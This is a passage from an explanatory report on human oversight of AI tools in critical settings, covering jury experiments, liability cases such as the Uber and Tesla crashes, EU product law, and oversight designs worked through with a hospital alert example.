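Random assignment makes these experiments good at detecting what changes people's judgement. If participants who are told about two readings are more lenient, the second reading is very probably the reason. The percentages are much less useful for predicting verdicts. Even if 75% of individuals side with the patient, patients may not win 75% of such cases, because jurors deliberate together and hear days of evidence.

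Real jurors also hear expert witnesses. The radiologist's expert could explain how hard the bleed was to see, and the patient's could explain why the AI's flag deserved more attention. Either explanation might matter more than the number of readings. Tobia and colleagues also excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who completed the survey because they failed comprehension checks, whereas a real jury might include such people. Including them in the analysis did not change the result.

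Most claims settle without a trial, but the experiments are still relevant because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. The experiments cannot measure the total risk a doctor faces from following or overruling a tool, because every participant already knew that someone had been hurt. A doctor who is right to overrule the AI usually prevents both the injury and the lawsuit. Tobia and colleagues therefore warn that a doctor who is confident that the advice is dangerous should not accept it just because jurors might be forgiving.

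None of this research tested cases in which a nurse followed a protocol, a dispatcher ignored an alert or a controller rejected a route. Those cases could turn out differently, especially if the employer had ordered the worker to follow the tool.

### Is there a duty to defer to a better machine?

As AI systems become more accurate than doctors at some tasks, a patient's lawyer might argue that overruling one is negligent in itself. Berz argues that better average performance does not create such a duty. Her argument, which is about English law and diagnostic tools, has four main parts:

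1. Negligence law asks what a reasonable person could understand and act on in the circumstances. It does not demand the choice with the best statistics.
2. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this doctor with this patient. The published figures rarely allow that comparison.
3. A doctor who cannot find out why a system made a recommendation has no good way to judge whether it applies to the patient.
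4. High average accuracy can hide poor results for people who were rare in the training data. A duty to defer would sacrifice them for the benefit of the majority.

Berz accepts that a duty to follow a tool can develop. The tool would need regulatory approval and an endorsement from a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. It would also have to suit the patient, and its output would have to come with a reason the doctor could understand. A doctor who then departed from its advice would have to justify doing so with a reason like Hart's catheter, because unease or a few bad experiences would not be enough.

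On her account, following the tool can also be negligent, for example if its output contradicts the patient's symptoms or the doctor uses it on a group of patients nobody has tested it on. In life-threatening cases, an unexplained output may create a duty to investigate further. That duty is reasonable when the doctor has time, but much harder to meet in an emergency.

The strongest argument against leaving doctors free to overrule the tool is that this would harm some patients. Suppose that in 100 cases the doctor is wrong in 10 and the tool in 5, and that both are wrong in only 2, where they give the same wrong answer. They disagree in 11 cases, and the doctor is right in only 3 of them, so a doctor who overruled the tool at every disagreement would make 5 more mistakes than one who always deferred to it. Overruling the tool reduces mistakes only if the doctor is right in more than half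 of the cases where they do it.

Medicine also routinely relies on averages. Doctors prescribe drugs because trials found that they helped most patients, even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work, and doctors can be negligent if they refuse to prescribe one and have no good reason. On this view, it is odd to demand an explanation for a machine's output when trials have shown that the machine works. Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require the use of diagnostic machines once they were demonstrably superior. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes a similar argument, that doctors could become negligent if they don't use accurate AI that would have prevented an error.

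Berz answers the comparison with drugs by arguing that drug trials must meet clear standards, while testing of medical AI does not yet offer the same assurance. This is a good objection to many current tools, but it weakens as testing improves. Her point about explanations is also less convincing for a tool that has done well in large trials on similar patients, since a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

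In the example, though, a doctor who overruled the machine only in the 3 cases where it alone was wrong would make 2 mistakes, fewer than either would make alone. A duty to defer would prevent those 3 corrections. The case for discretion is therefore strong when the doctor has information the machine lacks, as Hart did, and much weaker when both have only the same image. Requiring a reason specific to the patient, as Berz does, is a sensible way to distinguish these situations.

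Doctors would need to record that reason at the time. Berz describes English cases in which courts interpreted missing evidence against a party who should have kept it. In one, an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence about the noise. Courts could treat a hospital similarly if it deletes an AI system's outputs or never records why staff disagreed with them. A patient's argument for this would be stronger because the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs.

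### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can assign responsibility for an accident to a person who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC's summary, the moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen without anyone intending it.

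Every human in the loop risks being blamed for errors that their working conditions helped cause. If a deployer gives a nurse 15 seconds to check an output and the nurse approves a wrong one, the log records the approval but not the time pressure. An investigator who starts with the log will find a human error. Two road accidents show how far courts and prosecutors follow this pattern.

#### The Uber test driver

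On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was behind the wheel and had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed a one-second delay into its emergency response to avoid braking for false alarms. The car warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, too late for any human to react. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

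Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the accident, so no jury divided the blame between the company and its employee.

The case supports Elish's argument, since the nearest human was the only one convicted. The example is imperfect because Vasquez had some control. She could probably have avoided the collision if she had been watching the road, which was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and Uber had designed a job that depended on one person doing this for hours. The criminal case addressed her inattention but not Uber's decision to rely on her attention.

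#### The Tesla verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

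In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal accident involving Autopilot. It was the first federal jury verdict on such an accident. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that McGee, who had already settled with the victims, bore the other 67%. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

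The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, monitored the driver's attention with a camera, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. They said a camera would have made McGee pay attention, and automatic braking would have stopped the car even if he did not. By accepting this argument, the jury treated inattention as something the manufacturer should have expected and designed for.

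Tesla's marketing also counted against it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes a 2016 video, later revealed to be staged, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A company that has said this publicly will struggle to argue that the driver was the main safeguard. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side in *Benavides v. Tesla*, thinks such evidence helped produce the large punitive award.

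The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in July, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The groups say that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features, and that automatic braking for roadside objects could have made cars stop for nonexistent hazards. They also warn that manufacturers will leave out useful safety technology if including some of it makes them liable for not including more. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about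 $128 million.

If the verdict survives, it will be good evidence that courts can hold a tool's manufacturer liable as well as its operator. But the jury assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla. He also had more control than many operators do, since he chose to use Autopilot there and kept his foot on the accelerator. A nurse whose hospital requires a tool has less choice. The verdict also depended on injured people having the money and patience to pursue a manufacturer for years, whereas an employer can discipline a nurse within days.

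### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation from providers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and states that software, including AI, is a product, which was unclear under the 1985 directive. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the provider was negligent.

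Proving a defect in an AI system can be very difficult for a patient, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. In especially complex cases, the patient may only have to show that a defect was likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

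The directive also keeps an older rule that a provider's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage. For example, a provider whose defective tool harms a patient cannot pay less because a nurse should have caught the error. In the Florida case, by contrast, Tesla's share of the compensation reflected its 33% of the fault. An EU provider that has paid the patient may still try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

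A wrong output does not by itself prove a defect. Even a well-tested tool produces some false alerts and misses, and the provider can argue that nobody was entitled to expect perfection. The directive would also help little when the main problem was the deployer's own decision. If a hospital attaches a dangerous protocol to a reasonable alert, as St. Rose may have done, the patient would have to bring a negligence claim against the hospital or its staff.

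The European Commission proposed a second law for such claims, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and to prove that a defendant's negligence had led to a harmful AI output or to the lack of an output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving negligence to the law of each member state. The withdrawal probably makes little difference to operators who approve a tool's advice because, as Berz notes, the proposal assumed that proving negligence is no harder than usual when a person acts on advice from an AI system.

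## Designs that work within these limits

A deployer that finds a premise false can try to make it true, for example by hiring more nurses when the existing ones have no attention to spare. It can also choose a design that depends less on that premise. The six designs compared here differ in which outputs a person sees, when the person sees them, and whether the tool waits for an answer. A hospital or control room will often need two or three of these designs at once.

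### Approval of every output

In the most familiar design, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. This relies on all six premises for every output. It can work well when there are few outputs and the operator has the time and means to check them, as TenneT's grid planners do the evening before. It stops working as the volume grows. At five minutes per check, reviewing ten outputs a day takes 50 minutes, but reviewing 200 takes nearly 17 hours. The failure is hard to see from outside because an operator who has stopped reading the outputs approves them faster than one who still checks them.

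### Advice moved earlier

If operators have too little time, the deployer can try to give them the same decision sooner. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe the limit that grid operators work against:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

Suppose an overloaded power line will trip in 30 minutes. Getting a power plant to reduce its output takes 25 minutes, which leaves the operator 5 minutes to choose that remedy. Switching at a substation takes 5 minutes, which leaves 25. With a forecast two hours before the trip, the operator would have 95 and 115 minutes.

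A two-hour forecast is less accurate because some of the problems it predicts would have gone away by themselves. If the operator acts early on 100 predicted problems and 40 would have gone away, 40 of those actions are unnecessary. That is acceptable if each one delays an airline by a few minutes, but not if each exposes a patient to a risky treatment.

#### SMART in US air traffic control

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is trying this design on a national scale. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced on 22 June that Air Space Intelligence would build SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The tool uses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict congestion, mostly before aircraft depart. AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy on the aim, which is for controllers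 to resolve a potential conflict "an hour and a half or two hours" ahead by slightly changing one flight path, instead of seeing it 15 minutes ahead.

Daleo reports in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that in June officials planned to start using SMART in September, in airspace at 24,000 feet and above. SMART started on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

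FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to adopt them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so the design keeps the AI out of decisions that take seconds. Rejecting a good recommendation usually causes a delay. Adopting a bad one could send too many aircraft into one controller's airspace, but the controller can still separate them.

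SMART would probably have done little to prevent the collision at Reagan National, because the helicopter was not on an airline schedule and the conflict developed within minutes.

Since 2021, Alaska Airlines has used a tool from the same company to suggest routes, which its dispatchers can accept or change. The airline says the tool saves about a million gallons of fuel a year. Rose (2026) reports in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* that the dispatchers were sceptical until they saw results, and that there are doubts about whether the technology can scale up to the whole US airspace.

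More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to pause SMART. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), says frontline staff had only a few days' notice of the launch, or none. The lawmakers had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no training. They warned that overworked staff are especially prone to automation bias. They asked whether the FAA had classified SMART as "high-impact" AI, which under federal policy requires testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and sufficient operator training.

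The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. It would have run until about 20 December, but the FAA expanded use of the tool after 50 days. The FAA did not address the questions about testing and training in its announcement. Eight weeks earlier, Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace", according to Ryan (2026) in *Duffy*. The International Federation of Airworthiness contrasts the debate over SMART with the 15 years of research and verification behind ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, one of the sceptics, found a conversation with the head of the FAA partly reassuring.

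The FAA says SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by the time of the expansion, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying in total. The figures are evidence that the tool can save fuel, but a test of human oversight would also need the number of recommendations that managers rejected and the number that turned out to be wrong, which the figures do not include.

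It is also unclear who can refuse a recommendation. Klawans (2026) reports in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* that controllers can heed or ignore the recommendations, but according to Ryan, local managers decide. The lawmakers asked whether a controller can override a recommendation that a manager has already accepted. If not, SMART gives the manager more time, but the controller who has to handle the resulting traffic has no say in the decision.

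### Human effort assigned by risk

When human attention is scarce, a deployer can direct more of it to the outputs most likely to matter. The software scores each case, and the score determines how much human work it gets. Conklin and colleagues describe this as the standard approach in cybersecurity, where analysts examine the riskiest events and software handles the rest.

The best evidence for this design comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial randomly assigned half of about 106,000 women to a different arrangement, in which AI software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

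In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
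| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in reading workload. Dropping the second reader for every scan would have cut the workload by 50%, so only a small share of scans still had a second reader.

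The improvement in detection is hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, a 12% difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, and others may have been dangerous but would have taken more than two years to appear. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these possibilities. Still, the most important result for a deployer short of radiologists is that the trial found no sign that removing most of the second readings led radiologists to miss more cancers.

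The trial also cannot separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of the marks on them. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial is not evidence for letting the software clear women by itself.

This design fails when the software gives a low score to a dangerous case, because the case then gets the least human attention. The single reader may also look less carefully at a scan with a low score. If that reader misses a cancer, a lawsuit might follow, and the defense could not cite a second reading. Mock jurors were more lenient when there had been one. Mammograms can wait for hours or days, so radiologists can spread the work out. An emergency department that copied the design would save attention but still have to deal with each high-risk patient immediately.

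### Review that adapts to the operator's workload

Sorting by risk assumes that the reviewer's capacity stays constant from one flagged case to the next. Conklin and colleagues question this assumption for the submarine technician who has to watch a cybersecurity display while operating the combat systems. They propose estimating the technician's workload from data the ship already records, rather than from body sensors, and adjusting the number of alerts shown accordingly.

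Under their draft rules, a torpedo in the water means a high workload. So does moving at periscope depth, tracking more than 15 other vessels, or making three or more manoeuvres within an hour. Running deep or using the training displays counts as low. Depending on the workload and the risk of the alert, the system would choose one of four levels of review:

- The software handles the alert alone and keeps a record.
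- The technician checks the single riskiest step in the software's reasoning.
- The technician checks all of the reasoning.
- Specialists on shore take over, if the submarine can communicate with them.

The system would track the ship's exposure to attack separately. During a routine communications session, the crew may have little to do while the network is open to the outside, so the system should let more alerts through. It should show fewer when the crew is evading a torpedo and the network has no outside connection.

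The design is untested. Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that data about the ship's surroundings can predict how well people review alerts, a hypothesis that could be false. They also warn that if the software handles more alerts alone whenever the technician is busy, the technician may learn to approve the rest without checking them. They therefore require a record of every hidden alert for later audit, and occasional forced reviews of alerts the software would otherwise handle alone.

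The display could also hide alerts in the shallow, crowded waters where an intrusion is most dangerous. Conklin and colleagues reply that it would hide only low-value alerts when workload is high. This helps if the software judges the value of alerts correctly, but it would also hide signs of an intrusion that it misjudged as harmless. The draft rules exclude some signals that an attacker could influence, but the proposed estimate of the technician's capacity includes the number of alerts, so an attacker might exploit the system by trying to inflate that number.

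A hospital could test a safer version that uses the number of recent admissions to redirect alerts instead of hiding them. When a ward is overloaded, its alerts would go to a nurse elsewhere. This only works if the hospital has such a nurse, and if the whole hospital isn't overloaded at the same time.

### Autonomous action with a veto and a fallback state

A tool can also act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In one of the railway designs that Mussi and colleagues describe, the AI detects delays, chooses new routes or speeds for trains and carries out its decisions. Supervisors review its performance and adjust its settings, such as which trains have priority.

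The veto works only if the supervisor can assess a change before it takes effect. If the software reroutes a train 3 minutes before it reaches the junction and the supervisor needs 4 minutes to understand why, the train will reach the junction before the supervisor can judge whether to veto the change.

A fallback state can give a human supervisor more time to respond. It is a condition the system can enter without human help and in which little harm follows, such as a train waiting at a red signal. Aircraft have no such state because they cannot stop in the air. If a hospital tool that adjusts a patient's oxygen keeps the last setting, that may be safe for a minute but dangerous for an hour.

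A fallback state that is harmless for one machine can also be dangerous when many enter it at once. One stopped robotaxi is a nuisance, but in the San Francisco blackout the stopped cars blocked ambulances and fire crews. A deployer should therefore test the fallback with the whole fleet in it at once.

### Audit of samples afterwards

In the last design, nobody checks outputs before they take effect. Auditors later examine a sample and can change, restrict or switch off the tool. They can work at a quiet desk at their own pace and see patterns that no individual nurse could.

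The size of the sample determines what they can find. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains at least one wrong output is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If only one output in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 26%, and the auditors need a sample of about 3,000 to reach 95%. Random sampling therefore works well for finding common errors but poorly for rare ones. The sample also has to include cases that the tool did not flag, or the auditors will never find what it missed.

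An audit comes too late to help the people whose cases it samples. If a tool makes ten dangerous errors a day and the auditors meet weekly, 70 have taken effect by the time they meet. Auditing suits errors that are reversible or do little harm individually, and it works best alongside another design that handles urgent cases.

### The designs against the six premises

"Full" in this table means that the design fails if the premise is false. "Reduced" means that it can tolerate some failure.

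| Design | Time | Attention | Fit with the work | Skill | Authority | No punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Advice moved earlier | Reduced | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Effort assigned by risk | Full | Reduced | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Review adapted to workload | Full | Reduced at busy times | Full | Full | Full | Full |
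| Autonomous action with veto and fallback | Reduced if the fallback is safe | Reduced if the fallback is safe | Reduced | Full | Full | Full |
| Audit of samples | None, but too late for the case itself | Reduced | Reduced | Full | Full, over the tool itself | Reduced |

Giving advice earlier, assigning effort by risk, and adapting review to workload each address only one premise. For example, earlier advice does not help an operator who has no spare attention, and it may make things worse by adding false alarms.

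All six designs depend on a person with the skill to recognise that something is wrong and the authority to act on it, whether that person is a nurse at the bedside or an auditor a week later. A deployer can make training cheaper by changing who needs the skill and how quickly they must use it, but human oversight still requires someone who has it.

*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) rates aviation designs as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each of ten areas, including safety, human factors and liability. It may be worth accepting a tolerable rating in one area to improve another. That makes sense for a trade-off between cost and fuel use, but not for the six premises, because meeting one does not make up for failing another.

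### The case for removing the human check

If the operator cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the tool is more accurate than the operator, omitting the operator's check may be safer. The operator's overrides would replace right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse, and waiting for approval would add delay.

The best-known support for this argument is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

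Those experiments used older AI, and few of them divided the work between person and machine in advance. Later evidence fits the same pattern where the AI is clearly stronger. Physicians using GPT-4 in the trial by Goh and colleagues did worse than GPT-4 alone, and the Indonesian doctors often misjudged heart risk despite very accurate advice. As AI improves, it will be clearly stronger at more tasks. The Swedish trial is more hopeful for human involvement, since its division of labour beat two radiologists. However, it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so we cannot tell whether the radiologists improved on the software.

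Aviation has already reduced human authority in one case. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller had told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, while the cargo plane's system told its crew to descend. The jet's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. International rules now tell pilots to follow the system even if a controller contradicts it.

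This is a strong example because the controller had older information than the two systems, which coordinated their instructions, and because there was no time for discussion. Each system also does one narrow task that engineers had tested for years. The example gives much weaker support for removing a nurse who can see a dialysis catheter that the software cannot.

#### Accountability and rare failures

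Somebody has to answer for a decision that harms a patient, as defenders of human review argue, but this does not require a person to approve each output. A hospital can name a senior doctor to decide whether the tool stays in use, and give that doctor access to the audits and the power to switch it off. That doctor has far more control than a nurse who has 15 seconds for each approval and whose name is in the log mostly so that there is somebody to blame.

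The argument from rare failures is better. If a tool handles 10,000 test cases without a disastrous error, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For a hospital network with a million cases a year, that means up to about 300 disastrous errors a year. An experiment with a few hundred cases can show that the AI is better on average even if none of these errors occur in it.

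A human check could be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, because it may catch rare, disastrous errors. Suppose that in 10,000 cases the tool makes one disastrous error that does 100 units of harm, while the check adds 20 minor errors that do 1 unit each. If operators catch half of such disastrous errors, the check prevents 50 units of harm on average, more than the 20 it adds. If they catch only 10%, it prevents just 10, so removing it is safer.

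Safety then depends on whether people catch rare errors, and there is little reason to expect that they will. The Uber test driver had that job and failed at it. A fixed limit in the software, such as a maximum dose, doesn't rely on anyone's attention and will often protect better against a foreseen disaster. People are more useful against unforeseen ones, particularly when one fault affects many patients or vehicles at once and someone has to stop the whole system.

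The case for removing human approval of individual outputs is good when trials on similar cases have shown that the tool does better alone than with a person, and when the operator has no information that the tool lacks. Few tools in critical operations have been through such trials. Where one has, the deployer should still audit it and keep a person with the authority to shut it down.

### One alert tool and six premises

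The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has 500 patients on its wards, and on an average day 15 of them deteriorate and need rapid fluids. An AI tool produces 60 alerts a day, of which 12 are right. Every alert recommends fluids, which start once a nurse approves. The ward nurses together have six hours a day for checking alerts.

**Time.** The alert comes 45 minutes before treatment would be too late. A nurse takes 15 minutes to notice it, 10 to examine the patient and 25 to start the fluids. That adds up to 50 minutes, so the design fails the time-available test. The hospital then makes the tool more sensitive to small changes so that it alerts earlier. Alerts now come two hours before the cutoff, but there are 100 a day, and still only 12 are right.

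**Attention.** Examining the patients behind 100 alerts would take nearly 17 hours at 10 minutes each, so the hospital sends nurses only the 30 alerts with the highest risk scores. These take five hours and include 10 of the 12 correct alerts. Nurses do not receive the other two, so two patients a day lose the benefit of their alert. When a ward has had many admissions in the past hour, its alerts go to a nurse on another ward.

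**Fit with the work.** On a trial shift, nurses have to walk to a computer and type in how much each patient has drunk and urinated. This adds 5 minutes per alert and raises the total time from 5 hours to 7.5. The hospital then sends the alerts to the phones nurses already carry and fills in the data from the patient's record, which brings the total back to 5 hours.

**Skill.** The hospital tests its nurses on prepared cases in the same proportions. They approve 9 of the 10 right alerts but reject only 11 of the 20 wrong ones, so 9 patients a day would get fluids they don't need. The hospital removes the recommendation to give fluids. Nurses record their own judgement before they see the risk score, and order a quick blood test if they are unsure. When the hospital tests them again, they reject 17 of the 20 wrong alerts.

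This adds 2 minutes per alert, so the checks now take up all six hours. To free up time, the hospital raises the cut-off so that there are only 25 alerts a day, of which 9 are right, and the checks take five hours again. The blood test can add 30 minutes, so getting from alert to fluids now takes up to 82 of the 120 minutes available. If nurses judge alerts as accurately as they did in the test, they approve about 8 of the 9 right alerts and reject about 14 of the 16 wrong ones.

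**Authority.** Hospital policy requires a doctor to countersign each time a nurse rejects an alert. Waiting for the signature takes 10 minutes, or more than two hours a day for 14 rejections, so nurses start approving doubtful alerts to avoid the wait. Rejections fall to 9 a day, and seven patients a day get unnecessary fluids instead of two. The hospital then lets nurses reject an alert by choosing a reason on the phone and asks for the doctor's signature on the fluids instead, and rejections return to 14 a day.

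The hospital states in writing that rejecting an alert after an examination, with a recorded reason, is not misconduct. About once a day, a nurse rejects an alert that turns out to be right. If the hospital disciplined nurses for this, they could protect themselves by approving all 25 alerts. One more patient a day would then get fluids in time, but 14 more would get them unnecessarily.

It also audits every patient who deteriorated, since a random sample of records would contain few of them. In a typical week, 49 of these 105 patients did not get early treatment through the tool. In 7 of those cases, a nurse had rejected the alert. In the other 42, nurses had no alert to act on because the tool had produced none or the alert had fallen below the hospital's cut-off.

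The final design treats 8 of the 15 patients early each day and gives two others fluids they don't need. If the tool started fluids by itself after every early alert, it would treat 12 early but give 88 others unnecessary fluids, so the human check is worth keeping here.

Whether the tool is worth keeping depends on how many of the eight patients nurses would have noticed without it. If they would have noticed five, the tool helps three more patients a day and takes five hours of nursing time, or 100 minutes per additional patient. That may well be a good use of the time. If a trial period showed that nurses would have noticed all eight, the hospital should switch the tool off to free up those five hours.
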